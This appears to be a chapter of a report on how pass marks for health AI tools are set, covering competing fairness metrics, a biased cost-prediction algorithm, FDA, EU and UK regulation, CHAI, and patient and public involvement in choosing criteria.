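Such lists include only the failures that somebody has thought of. For AI agents, which act with some independence, CHAI (2026) recommends asking clinicians how they would supervise a person doing the same job. The developer should then add mistakes that a person would almost never make, such as carrying on silently when the situation called for help. A nurse's supervisor would listen for missed warning signs, but might not think to check whether the nurse answers the same question differently from one day to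 the next. For agents that speak to patients, CHAI also advises making it an unconditional requirement to pass on clinical red flags, so that nobody relaxes it for a goal such as shorter calls.

CHAI's checklist contains a cruder measure of risk, taken from an international forum of device regulators. It puts a tool in one of four classes based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the tool's output matters to the decision. The assistant would probably fall in class III, the second highest, because pre-eclampsia can be critical and the instruction determines what the user does next. The class indicates how demanding the evaluation should be, but not which failures to test for.

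### Competing measures of fairness

"Fair" has several mathematical meanings. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) defines three that are common for tools that predict whether someone has, or will get, a condition:

- *Equal sensitivity*, also called equal opportunity: among people with the condition, the tool flags the same share of each group. In symbols, P(flagged | condition, group A) = P(flagged | condition, group B).
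- *Equal positive predictive value*, or predictive parity: among the people flagged, the same share of each group has the condition. That is, P(condition | flagged, group A) = P(condition | flagged, group B).
- *Calibration within groups*: a risk score means what it says in every group. Of the people with a score of 20%, one in five has the condition, whichever group they belong to.

All three seem like reasonable requirements for a fair tool. A patient with the disease will care most about sensitivity, a doctor who has to act on an alarm will care about predictive value, and someone weighing a risk against a treatment's side effects will care about calibration.

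The measures can conflict when the condition is more common in one group than another. For example, a tool might give everyone a risk score of either 20% or 2%, with the scores correct in both groups, and flag everyone who scores 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scored 20% and flagged | 500 | 100 |
| … of whom have the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Scored 2% and not flagged | 500 | 900 |
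| … of whom have the condition | 10 | 18 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 53% |

The tool is calibrated in both groups and its alarms are equally reliable, but it misses nearly half of the cases in group B. To raise sensitivity there to 91%, it would have to flag about 730 more people whose risk is only 2%, and the predictive value in group B would fall to about 4%. The team could also make sensitivity equal by ignoring high-risk people in group A until the tool missed nearly half of the cases there too. That would close the gap without helping anyone, so a limit on the difference between groups should come with a minimum for each group. CHAI's figures for the quality of chatbot answers include both a limit on the difference and a minimum for each group.

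The conflict isn't peculiar to these numbers. Rearranging the formula for positive predictive value (PPV) gives

1 − specificity = sensitivity × prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

If a tool has the same sensitivity and predictive value in two groups with different prevalence, its specificity must differ between them, and healthy people in one group will get false alarms more often. The exception is a perfect tool, which raises no false alarms. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) cites proofs from 2016 and 2017 of a similar result for risk scores: a calibrated score cannot also have equal error rates across groups unless it predicts perfectly or the condition is equally common in each group.

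The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) asks whether a tool maintains calibration "by producing outcomes that are independent of protected classes" such as race or sex. Read literally, this is impossible when a disease is more common in one class, because a calibrated tool will then give that class higher scores on average. CHAI's guide also combines several ideas under fairness, including consistent performance across groups and outcomes that do not depend on race or gender. A developer has to choose between these ideas before writing a test.

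Training a model to represent two groups in the same way can worsen its calibration. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness* (2026) reports experiments with this method on non-medical data. In one dataset, the calibration slope for the group with the lower prevalence fell from 0.96 to 0.06, where 1 is ideal, which means the scores for that group had become far too extreme.

The choice of measure should depend on what happens after the tool flags a patient. If a flag leads to a cheap and harmless check, missed cases are the main concern, and equal sensitivity is a sensible choice. If it leads to surgery, predictive value matters more. *KAISEN* (2026) presents an auditing method that reports all the main measures and leaves the hospital to decide which violations are unacceptable. This makes the trade-off explicit, but a hospital that waits for the results before deciding could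 pick the measure on which its favourite tool does best.

Evaluators also need to interpret gaps in performance between groups. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) reports that one model, at 90% specificity, had lower sensitivity for Black participants than for White participants. The researchers examined whether differences in clinical risk factors could explain such gaps. An explanation may help the developer find a remedy, but the model still misses a larger share of cancers in Black participants.

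Small groups cause a different problem, because even a large gap between them may not be statistically significant. *Fairmetrics* (2025), which presents software for comparing groups, counts a difference as significant if its confidence interval excludes zero. Suppose an assistant catches 190 of 200 emergencies described in English and 17 of 20 described in Spanish. The gap is ten points, but its 95% interval runs from about −6 to +26, so the difference is not significant. An evaluator still could not conclude that the assistant works equally well in both languages, because the data are also compatible with a gap of 25 points.

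### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

A tool can satisfy a well-chosen fairness measure and still be unfair if the developer measures the wrong thing. In the best-known case, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were applied to about 200 million people a year. The software's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs, who would then get help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments, but it predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year.

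The researchers had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software was well calibrated as a predictor of cost, because Black and White patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

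The bias arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this was due to discrimination and to barriers such as transport, work and distrust of the health system. The software was biased even though it did not use race as an input. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, but would have made up 46.5% if equally sick patients had had the same chance of selection. Doctors decided who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of this difference.

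Cost was a defensible choice because the programme was partly meant to save money, sicker patients generally cost more, and insurers' records contain the figures. A Society of Actuaries evaluation of ten leading algorithms had also judged them by how well they predicted cost. But the claim was about patients' need, and the accuracy figures for predicting cost did not show that cost and need had diverged.

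To see how much the prediction target mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same data with different targets. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to try predicting a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

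CHAI's checklist now has five questions about stand-in measures of this kind, with cost as the example. One is whether a "ground truth" is available to use instead.

### Criteria for the maternity assistant

The team can replace "safe" and "fair" with measurable criteria. It has to set a pass mark for each criterion before it tests anything.

1. In cases where clinicians would say "go to hospital now", the assistant gives that instruction at least __% of the time, for each of the seven symptoms in the purpose statement.
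2. In no more than __% of those answers does the surrounding text suggest that the user can wait.
3. In cases where clinicians would say "mention it at the next appointment", the assistant sends the user to hospital no more than __% of the time.
4. The assistant meets the first criterion in Spanish as well as in English, and its sensitivity on the same cases differs by no more than __ points between the two.
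5. Adding the user's race, income or insurance status to a message changes the instruction in no more than __% of cases.

The first three criteria come from the list of failures. The fourth uses equal sensitivity because a missed emergency is the worst error the assistant can make. Calibration doesn't apply, since the assistant gives no risk score. Testing the same cases in both languages avoids the conflict between fairness measures, because emergencies are then equally common in both. The conflict will return in real use. If pre-eclampsia is more common at one clinic than another, a larger share of the alarms there will be correct, even if the assistant treats patients at both alike.

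The fifth follows a measure in CHAI's chatbot framework, which allows such details to change fewer than 1% of outputs. The framework also mentions age, but the team leaves it out because a pregnant user's age can affect her medical risk.

The team also has to decide what counts as an emergency, so it asks clinicians to judge each written case. Counting the users who were later admitted to hospital would be easier, but it would repeat the mistake of the cost algorithm, because admission depends on who had a car, who had childcare, and whom the staff took seriously. Clinicians' judgement is also a stand-in, and they can make the same mistakes as each other, but it does not depend on whether the user managed to reach a hospital.

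Evaluators need to apply the first and third criteria together, because an assistant that told everyone to go to hospital would have perfect sensitivity in both languages and pass every criterion except the third.

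## Which institutions set the criteria

The maternity team's criteria still lack pass marks, and no US law specifies them, which is normal for a health AI tool. Institutions with legal power mostly require a developer to have criteria and meet them, while the organisations that publish specific pass marks can't enforce them.

| Institution | What it sets | What happens if a tool falls short |
|---|---|---|
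| Regulators, such as the FDA and MHRA | The evidence a developer needs for the purpose it claims | The developer can't legally sell the tool for that purpose |
| Standards bodies, such as ISO | Methods for design, risk management and testing | Nothing, unless a law or contract makes the standard compulsory |
| Hospital accreditors, such as the Joint Commission | How a hospital should choose and supervise its tools | The hospital could lose accreditation, though the AI guidance so far is voluntary |
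| Industry coalitions, such as CHAI | Checklists and suggested thresholds | Nothing |
| Buyers | Contract terms, and tests on their own patients | No sale |
| Developers | The purpose statement, most criteria and most pass marks | The developer decides whether to fix the tool, narrow its purpose or drop it |

A standard can gain legal force. ISO 13485, on quality management for medical devices, was voluntary in the US until February 2026, when the FDA made it part of its regulations. Manufacturers must now include acceptance criteria, the industry's term for criteria with their pass marks, in their test plans, but the standard does not specify what the marks should be.

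The FDA doesn't usually publish pass marks. Most developers get a device onto the US market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already there, so the older device's performance serves as a rough minimum. Generative tools have few older devices to compare with. One precedent is UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that takes companies through FDA review, describes UpDoc as a conversation built around a fixed medical protocol. The fixed protocol may be why The Medical Futurist still counted no generative devices on the FDA's list.

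### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states that it proposes no policy change and sets no expectations about evidence, and the agency leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. A developer who followed every suggestion therefore could not be sure that a reviewer would accept the result.

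Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington. The FDA issued a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, it made policy through individual decisions. In 2020, for example, it approved the first plans for updating an AI device after release, well before Congress authorised such plans. Developers of generative tools may likewise learn more from the next few clearances than from the current paper.

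### The risk grid

The FDA proposes to judge a tool's risk by how independently it acts and how badly someone could be hurt by relying on a wrong output. The least independent tools give information, such as a score for future heart disease, without pointing to any action. Tools at the second level direct the user to do something, those at the third act under a clinician's supervision, and those at the fourth act alone.

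Innolitics lists some of the FDA's examples of risk levels. Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain is high risk, even though both are "just information". A tool that autonomously prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank as lower risk than one that ordered clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

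The FDA would judge how directive a tool is by the substance of its output, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. Reviewers would consider whole conversations, because a chat can start with general information and end with an instruction. They would count too much caution as an error as well as too little, so a tool that sends everyone to hospital would be considered harmful. The FDA is considering whether tools for patients are riskier than tools for clinicians, since patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. The maternity assistant gives patients instructions that could lead to a death if they are wrong, so its risk would rank high for a tool that takes no action itself.

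*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, but independence is a fairly loose proxy for probability. When a tool acts more independently, fewer people can catch its errors, but the grid doesn't measure how often it makes them. Two triage tools with the same purpose statement would have the same position on the grid even if one missed ten times as many emergencies. A developer could use the grid to judge how much evidence to collect, but it doesn't specify what results that evidence has to show.

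Covington points out that the FDA doesn't specify how much scrutiny each part of the grid calls for, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the business federation, says in its comments that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples from several areas of medicine. It also worries that small differences in how a company describes a device will produce large differences in what the FDA demands, leading companies to design around the boundaries instead of the risks. This seems realistic, given how much already depends on the words "in the next 24 hours" in the FDA's guidance on decision support.

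The Chamber also objects to treating patient-facing tools as riskier by default. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a patient to discuss at a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. It argues that the risk depends on whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. This seems right, but the maternity assistant would still count as riskier under that test, because its users may act on its instructions before they speak to anyone.

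### An examination modelled on medical training

The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to evaluation before release, similar to the way trainee doctors pass exams and then practise under supervision. The software would first go through benchmarking, a large number of standardised tests without patients. The next stage would be *clinical confirmation*, evidence that the device works under real or clinically representative conditions.

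The developer would have to test the finished device. Eglovitch quotes the FDA as saying this means the device "as configured and intended to be deployed", not the language model alone. Developers add instructions, reference documents and safety filters to a model, and each can change its answers. A model with excellent scores on medical exams could fail inside a maternity assistant if a safety filter blocked every message that mentioned bleeding.

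The FDA suggests ten elements for benchmarking, from which a developer would choose according to the device's purpose and risk.

| Area | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety (three elements) | Recognising emergencies; staying within the stated purpose, even when a user tries to push past it; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency (four) | Medical knowledge; asking the right follow-up questions; calculations such as doses; clear communication |
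| Generalisability (two) | Consistent answers when a question is repeated or reworded; performance across demographic groups, dialects and levels of literacy |
| Agents (one) | Planning several steps safely, noticing errors, and stopping for human approval before doing anything irreversible |

Answering forbidden questions or refusing too many legitimate ones would count as failing to keep to the stated purpose. The people who mark the answers should be independent of both the device developer and the company that made the underlying model. The FDA would expect the same independence of a language model used as an automated grader.

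Clinical confirmation could take five forms, which Innolitics lists in order of rigour:

- running the device on stored inputs from real patients
- a silent trial
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- expert review of how it handled real cases
- a prospective study, which follows patients from the time they use the device

The FDA says it might not require a prospective study for every device. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if devices are monitored more closely afterwards. Among other questions, it asks the public how a developer should choose among the five.

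Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether independent third parties could maintain test datasets, run parts of the assessment or provide expert graders. Innolitics favors a common test because reviewers could then compare scores across products. But AdvaMed, the trade association for device makers, wants the FDA to remain the only federal regulator of AI devices and prefers consensus standards to new third-party evaluation frameworks.

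To help device developers that build on another company's language model, the FDA suggests that model companies could voluntarily file confidential information, which the developers could cite with permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a filing would not authorise the model for any medical use. It is also unclear why model companies would file, since the FDA itself mentions their "limited incentive to disclose".

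### Where the acceptance criteria are supposed to come from

The FDA's paper offers little help in filling in the maternity team's blanks. Lenz, a specialist in medical device regulation, explains that acceptance criteria should come from design inputs, the written requirements for a product. For an infusion pump, one requirement might be the rate at which it delivers a drug, and the acceptance criterion would be the largest error allowed in that rate. The FDA acknowledges that generative devices produce varied outputs and may change continuously, but it never discusses how to write design inputs for them. Lenz argues that this question should come before any discussion of risk or testing methods.

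The FDA wants developers to set their acceptance criteria in advance, but the closest it comes to explaining how is its discussion of what to compare a device with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* quotes two options: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or "a median clinician in practice". These standards could be very different, because about half of clinicians are better than the median one, while a panel can correct its members' individual mistakes. The FDA also leaves open whether the clinicians should be generalists or specialists and, as Digital Health Insights reports, whether to judge some devices together with the clinician who uses them.

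Whichever comparison the developer chooses, there is no figure to compare against until someone has tested clinicians on the same task. Even if the tool matches a clinician overall, someone still has to decide which errors are tolerable. An assistant could equal the median midwife across the seven symptoms and still be much worse at recognising reduced movement of the baby.

The Chamber objects to the word "competency" for a similar reason. It thinks the term implies a general, human-like ability, and would rather test specific tasks within the intended use, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The Chamber and the FDA differ partly in vocabulary, since the FDA also wants to select tests by intended use. But a doctor's exam works because a person who passes it can usually be trusted with related tasks it didn't cover. Nobody has shown that this holds for language models, so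 the Chamber's narrower approach is safer.

Lenz is also doubtful about the new terminology. Benchmarking and clinical confirmation look to her like verification and validation, the established terms for checking that a product meets its specification and that it meets its users' needs. If so, developers can use methods they already know. For generative tools, however, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a US trade group that also writes standards, told the FDA in a letter that no standardised protocols exist for proving clinical validity and accuracy. CTA calls this a barrier for hospitals and insurers too. Its own standard, CTA-2125, covers what information to disclose about an AI product, according to a speaker at an FDA hearing.

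### Who should answer for a tool's performance

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Few dispute that goal, but there is disagreement about who should do the work.

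Vaidya reported that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance. The Chamber, whose members include both device makers and health systems, wants the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies instead of writing them alone. Groups have also disagreed over whether the FDA needs new methods. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed considered the agency's existing capabilities sufficient, while the American College of Radiology said the FDA had to update its review pathways.

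Patient advocates have raised different concerns. In *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, the neuroscientist and autism advocate Ruttenberg (2026) criticises the FDA for not mentioning neurodivergent users. Testers who followed the FDA's list could check dialects and literacy levels and still miss a user who takes every phrase literally. At the November 2024 hearing that led to the paper, the patient advocate Grace Cordovano argued that patients are end users of these devices and must be able to give structured feedback. She added that they often have no idea where AI plays a part in their care, MedTech Dive reported. In *Testimony before the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health*, Steinbrook (2024) asked the FDA, on behalf of the consumer group Public Citizen, to require disclosure to patients. He also wanted training data to reflect the patients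 a device is meant to serve.

People disagree about accountability partly because they use the word for several duties. The developer is responsible for testing the finished device before release, and the FDA shows no sign of changing that. Responsibility for monitoring it afterwards is open to negotiation, and Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA has asked how to divide this work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others. Courts decide who pays for an injury, mostly under state law. Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how comparing a device with the average clinician would fit with legal liability.

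The providers' position is understandable, because a doctor who follows bad advice from a device can face a malpractice claim even though the developer was much better placed to find the fault. But the developer may not control everything either. When another company supplies the language model and updates it, the device can change without any action by the developer or the hospital. The FDA asks how developers should detect such updates, and contracts that require advance notice would be a sensible start. Regardless of who is liable, someone has to rerun the tests when the model changes, and only the developer already has them.

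### The EU's duty to fix thresholds in advance

EU law is more explicit about pass marks. Article 9 of the AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is a measure such as sensitivity, and a probabilistic threshold is a pass mark for how often something happens, such as missing no more than 5% of emergencies. Developers must also state the tool's accuracy in its instructions for use.

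An AI medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to review it. Such bodies, called "notified bodies", are usually private companies that governments have authorised, and they review most diagnostic software. qXR needed this review for its class IIb certificate.

The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. It was due to take effect in August 2027, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards developers would use to comply were late. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, so any such requirements would come mainly through device law.

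Even with a delay to the AI Act, European developers must set their pass marks before seeing the results. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires a clinical evaluation plan that specifies how the manufacturer will determine whether the benefits outweigh the risks, given the state of the art in medicine. The AI Act's wording is more specific and covers testing throughout development.

Neither law sets numerical thresholds. A developer could meet the requirement for a "prior defined" threshold by deciding in advance that its cancer detector needs only 60% sensitivity. The notified body would then have to argue that 60% doesn't suit the intended purpose. How strict the rule is in practice will depend heavily on how willing notified bodies are to make that argument, and on whether the new standards contain anything they can cite.

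### The UK's regulator and its advisers

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The MHRA applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which require a device to perform as its manufacturer intends. These rules come from an older EU directive and put much medical software in class I, the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products. Newer EU rules moved most such software into higher classes, so a tool may need an outside review for sale in France but not in England.

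The MHRA plans to raise its own classifications. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework, with recommendations planned for 2026. It also works through difficult cases with developers in the AI Airlock, the programme whose workshop on language models was described earlier. Until the law changes, its most detailed demands are in guidance, such as the advice on writing an intended purpose.

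In its evidence standards framework, NICE sets out 21 standards for digital health tools and asks for stronger evidence from tools that diagnose or guide treatment than from those that only give information. Developers can use it to find out what kind of study NICE would want, but not what result the study has to show. NICE can't keep a product off the market, and hospitals can buy products it has not recommended, as some did with AI for chest X-rays.

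The National Health Service (NHS) also sets criteria as a buyer. Its Digital Technology Assessment Criteria cover clinical safety, data protection, security, usability and whether a product can exchange data with other systems. Developers also have to follow an NHS standard on clinical risk management. These requirements affect sales, but a tool could meet them without anyone having shown that it improves patients' health.

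### CHAI, the Joint Commission and the US government

CHAI publishes the kind of numbers that regulators avoid, including the limit of 0.01% unsafe conversations for health-advice chatbots, but developers can ignore them without penalty. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with the Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 US healthcare organisations and programmes. The partnership could give CHAI more influence, because US hospitals need accreditation, or an equivalent state inspection, to receive payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. If the Joint Commission turned CHAI's advice into accreditation standards, most hospitals would have a strong reason to follow it.

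It has not gone that far. The joint guidance that the two organisations published in September 2025 is voluntary and addressed to hospitals. It covers seven subjects:

- policies and governance
- privacy and transparency
- data security
- quality monitoring
- confidential reporting of safety problems
- assessment of risk and bias
- staff training

The partners said they would follow the guidance with playbooks and a voluntary certification. A hospital that adopted the guidance would have a committee, a process for checking tools and a way to report faults, but it would still have to decide how many missed cases to accept.

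CHAI had earlier planned a network of "assurance labs" to test AI products, much like the third-party testers in the FDA's paper. Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that large technology companies in the coalition could influence tests of their smaller competitors' products. Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary in the Trump administration, told Politico in October 2025 that the health department did not support CHAI, and he likened its role to that of a cartel. CHAI counters that its work is voluntary and that it has no regulatory power.

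The government has a point about incumbents. A company with a large compliance department can answer 178 checklist questions far more easily than a start-up can, and an accreditor could make a voluntary checklist effectively mandatory. The same objection applies to the consensus standards that AdvaMed and the Chamber favour, because committees write them and large companies can best afford to send people to those committees. If the FDA adopts third-party testing, it will need rules on who pays the testers and who owns the test cases, whether or not CHAI is involved.

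### What buyers and developers decide for themselves

A hospital can set its own criteria through a contract. For example, it could require a sepsis tool to reach 85% sensitivity on the hospital's own records before buying it, or require notice before each software update. Large health systems have the statisticians and bargaining power to do this. A small rural hospital may have to accept the seller's figures, even though its patients may differ most from those in the seller's tests.

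Developers set most of the criteria themselves. They know their product best, and they have an interest in choosing a threshold it can meet. Setting the threshold before the test stops them from adjusting it to fit the result, but they can still choose an easy one, so an outsider needs to see it early enough to object. In the EU, a notified body can challenge the developer's plan. In the US, a developer can send the FDA questions and a proposed test plan in a pre-submission, before making a formal application. Innolitics used one in 2024 to ask whether a language model could help grade a device's test results. Pre-submissions are optional, and neither process requires the developer to ask patients what error rate they would accept.

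## How patients and communities shape the criteria

A few researchers and public bodies have asked patients and the public that question anyway, and others have asked what other criteria a tool should have to meet. Whether the answers change anything depends on how much power the organisers give participants and how early they give it.

Abejirinde, Itanyi and colleagues (2025), in *Principles and Practices of Community Engagement in AI for Population Health*, use a scale of five degrees from the International Association for Public Participation. Applied to the criteria for a health AI tool, it might look like this:

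| Degree | What patients or communities do |
|---|---|
| Inform | Hear which criteria the developer has chosen |
| Consult | Comment on the criteria, which the developer may or may not change |
| Involve | Work with the team, which tries to address their concerns |
| Collaborate | Help to decide on the criteria |
| Empower | Lead the decision |

A project can aim for the kind of patient and community involvement at the bottom of this table and end up with the kind near the top. Abejirinde and colleagues held a 90-minute workshop in Ontario to rank principles for involving communities in AI, as part of a project on two models that predict diabetes and its complications. Of the 30 people there, six were patients or caregivers, 12 belonged to the project team and three represented its funder. The ten principles included "power-sharing" and "empowerment", but neither ranked in the top six. The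 ranking was pooled, so it doesn't show whether the patients agreed. The team had already built and validated both models, so the workshop could not affect how it had judged their accuracy.

### Comment periods

In a comment period, an institution publishes questions and anyone can reply. This is a weak form of consultation because the institution writes the questions and doesn't have to act on the replies. The FDA collected its 500-odd comments on generative devices this way. In the UK, the National Commission that advises the MHRA on AI held a call for evidence from December 2025 to February 2026. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the call drew 761 responses, and that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules are sufficient to ensure safety. People who answer such a call usually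 have a stake in the subject, so the 73% is not an estimate of UK public opinion.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations in September and says they are based on this evidence, public deliberation, and meetings with professionals and industry. The government accepted all 44 less than a month later, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). But the recommendations are mostly about how the regulatory system should work, and none of the examples below sets a minimum standard for a tool to pass. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* highlights a probationary stage for new models, named after the sign on learner drivers' cars. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*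 lists continuous monitoring, public access to safety information and stronger powers to protect patients.

Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, told Healthcare Management that patients wanted to know when AI is in use, wanted it to support rather than replace clinicians, and wanted clear accountability. "That's exactly what our recommendations deliver," she said. The recommendations do match what patients wanted, but professional bodies and companies also contributed and may have asked for the same things, so an outsider can't tell from the match whose input influenced the recommendations.

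### Surveys

Researchers can ask people directly how accurate a medical AI must be. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults across Sweden in 2025. It covered triage of chest pain, triage of sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity). For each task, the researchers gave the accuracy of current human practice and asked how many cases an AI should be allowed to miss and how many people it should be allowed to refer needlessly.

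For chest pain, the comparison was with a triage nurse:

| | Emergencies referred, out of 100 | Needless referrals, out of 100 people who don't need one |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 84 | 66 |
| AI, minimum acceptable to physicians | 95 | 50 |
| AI, minimum acceptable to the public | 100 | 50 |

The nurse has 84% sensitivity and 34% specificity, as the first section defines those terms. Physicians wanted an AI to have 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and the public wanted 100% and 50%. Both groups also demanded that AI be more accurate than humans at the other two tasks.

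In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Rasmus Arvidsson notes that an AI could catch every emergency by calling everyone sick. The respondents also wanted fewer needless referrals, which would rule out such a tool. But a developer who adjusts a given tool to miss fewer emergencies will usually have to accept more false alarms, and respondents answered separate questions about the two, so they didn't have to choose between them. A better questionnaire for setting a pass mark would offer several achievable pairs of missed-emergency and false-alarm rates and ask which pair people prefer.

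Less than human accuracy may also be acceptable. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes in its introduction that even a modestly accurate tool can be worthwhile if it saves staff time or reaches people who would otherwise get no care. A chest-pain tool that is slightly worse than a nurse is more useful to people who can't phone a nurse than to those who can.

Random sampling makes this survey more representative than the online panels used in many studies of attitudes to AI. However, only 45% of the physicians (roughly 225) and 31% of the public (roughly 155) replied, and those who did may have had stronger views. Only about one in ten people in the general sample had used AI for health advice, so most were judging something they hadn't tried.

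The survey was not tied to any particular tool, so it changed no pass mark. A developer could still use its figures as a starting point, and would have little other evidence to use. The researchers note that it is often unclear how much developers consider users' preferences when they set their targets.

### Advisory groups

An advisory group meets the team repeatedly, so its members can learn the subject and challenge the team. AI-Multiply, a British research project, uses AI and health records to study people who have several long-term conditions and take many medicines. It recruited 30 public contributors across the UK, gave them introductory workshops on AI, and later had some of them sit in on technical meetings. Thompson, Bartle and colleagues (2025) examined the results of this involvement in *Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research*.

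The team asked contributors which outcomes an AI should predict. The researchers had been thinking of hospital readmission and death, but the contributors suggested quality of life, periods of wellness and independence, and were uneasy about predicting death. According to the project's log, the contributors' priorities were not in the data, because health records rarely include them. The researchers often had to turn down ideas they liked. A similar problem arose with the algorithm that predicted cost because insurers' records contained costs, but here somebody pointed out the gap. Involving patients earlier would not have filled it, because the team would have needed to collect new data to measure what patients wanted.

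AI-Multiply dealt with the disappointment by using traffic-light colours to show contributors how feasible each idea was. Contributors still complained that they didn't hear what had happened to their suggestions. One asked the team to say which ones it had not used and why, adding that "we learn from these". Another felt that the researchers were willing to listen but could not tell whether they had acted on anything.

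Patients and members of the public can also clearly influence a study without changing its criteria. In a Turkish hospital trial, nurses gave 60 surgical patients a short talk about what AI in healthcare can and can't do, and gave 60 others a talk of the same length about ordinary preparation for surgery. The trial tested the talk, not an AI tool. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026), in *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, report that three people with experience of surgery reviewed the materials beforehand. At their suggestion, the team cut promotional wording, made it clearer that staff remain responsible for decisions, and banned certain claims, such as that AI is always accurate. Six other members of the public discussed the findings after the analysis, and the researchers then rewrote the paper's discussion and its advice to practitioners.

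The researchers state that the six contributors, who joined after the analysis, "did not alter predefined outcomes or the analysis plan". The contributors also raised data privacy, which the team noted as a subject for future research because it was outside the trial's scope. They seem to have been consulted without influencing what counted as success, partly because they joined so late. Researchers should not change a trial's outcomes once they have seen the results, no matter who asks, so the contributors could only affect how the team described its findings. Patients can influence the criteria only if researchers involve them before the protocol is final.

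There is one partial exception. The team planned the trial to detect a two-point difference on an anxiety scale, and reports that both public contributors and researchers judged that difference to be meaningful. The smallest worthwhile difference is similar to a pass mark, and patients are well placed to say what it should be. Oddly, the paper's table of contributors' influence omits this judgment. The contributors seem to have endorsed the figure, but it isn't clear whether they could have changed it.

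### Deliberative panels

Deliberative panels give members of the public information, time and a chance to question experts before asking for their conclusions. This partly answers the objection that lay people don't know enough. But panels are small because they cost a lot per person, and the organisers choose the question and the briefing material.

*The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes work that the Health Foundation, a British charity, did as research partner to the National Commission. The work included three workshops that the polling company Ipsos ran in March and April 2026, online and in person, in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. The 78 participants broadly reflected the UK population. According to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, participants ranked accuracy highest.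 They also wanted stricter rules for riskier uses, monitoring after release, and human oversight, especially for diagnosis. They saw speed as a benefit that should come only after accuracy and oversight.

Participants generally wanted AI tools to be at least as good as a clinician doing the same job, "given enough time in a real-world setting". That is less demanding than the Swedish answer that AI should do better than people. The difference could come from the countries, the discussion or the wording. If "enough time" refers to the clinician, as it seems to, the standard is still quite strict, because an unhurried doctor is harder to match than one at the end of a long shift. It is also more specific than the FDA's "median clinician in practice", who may well be short of time.

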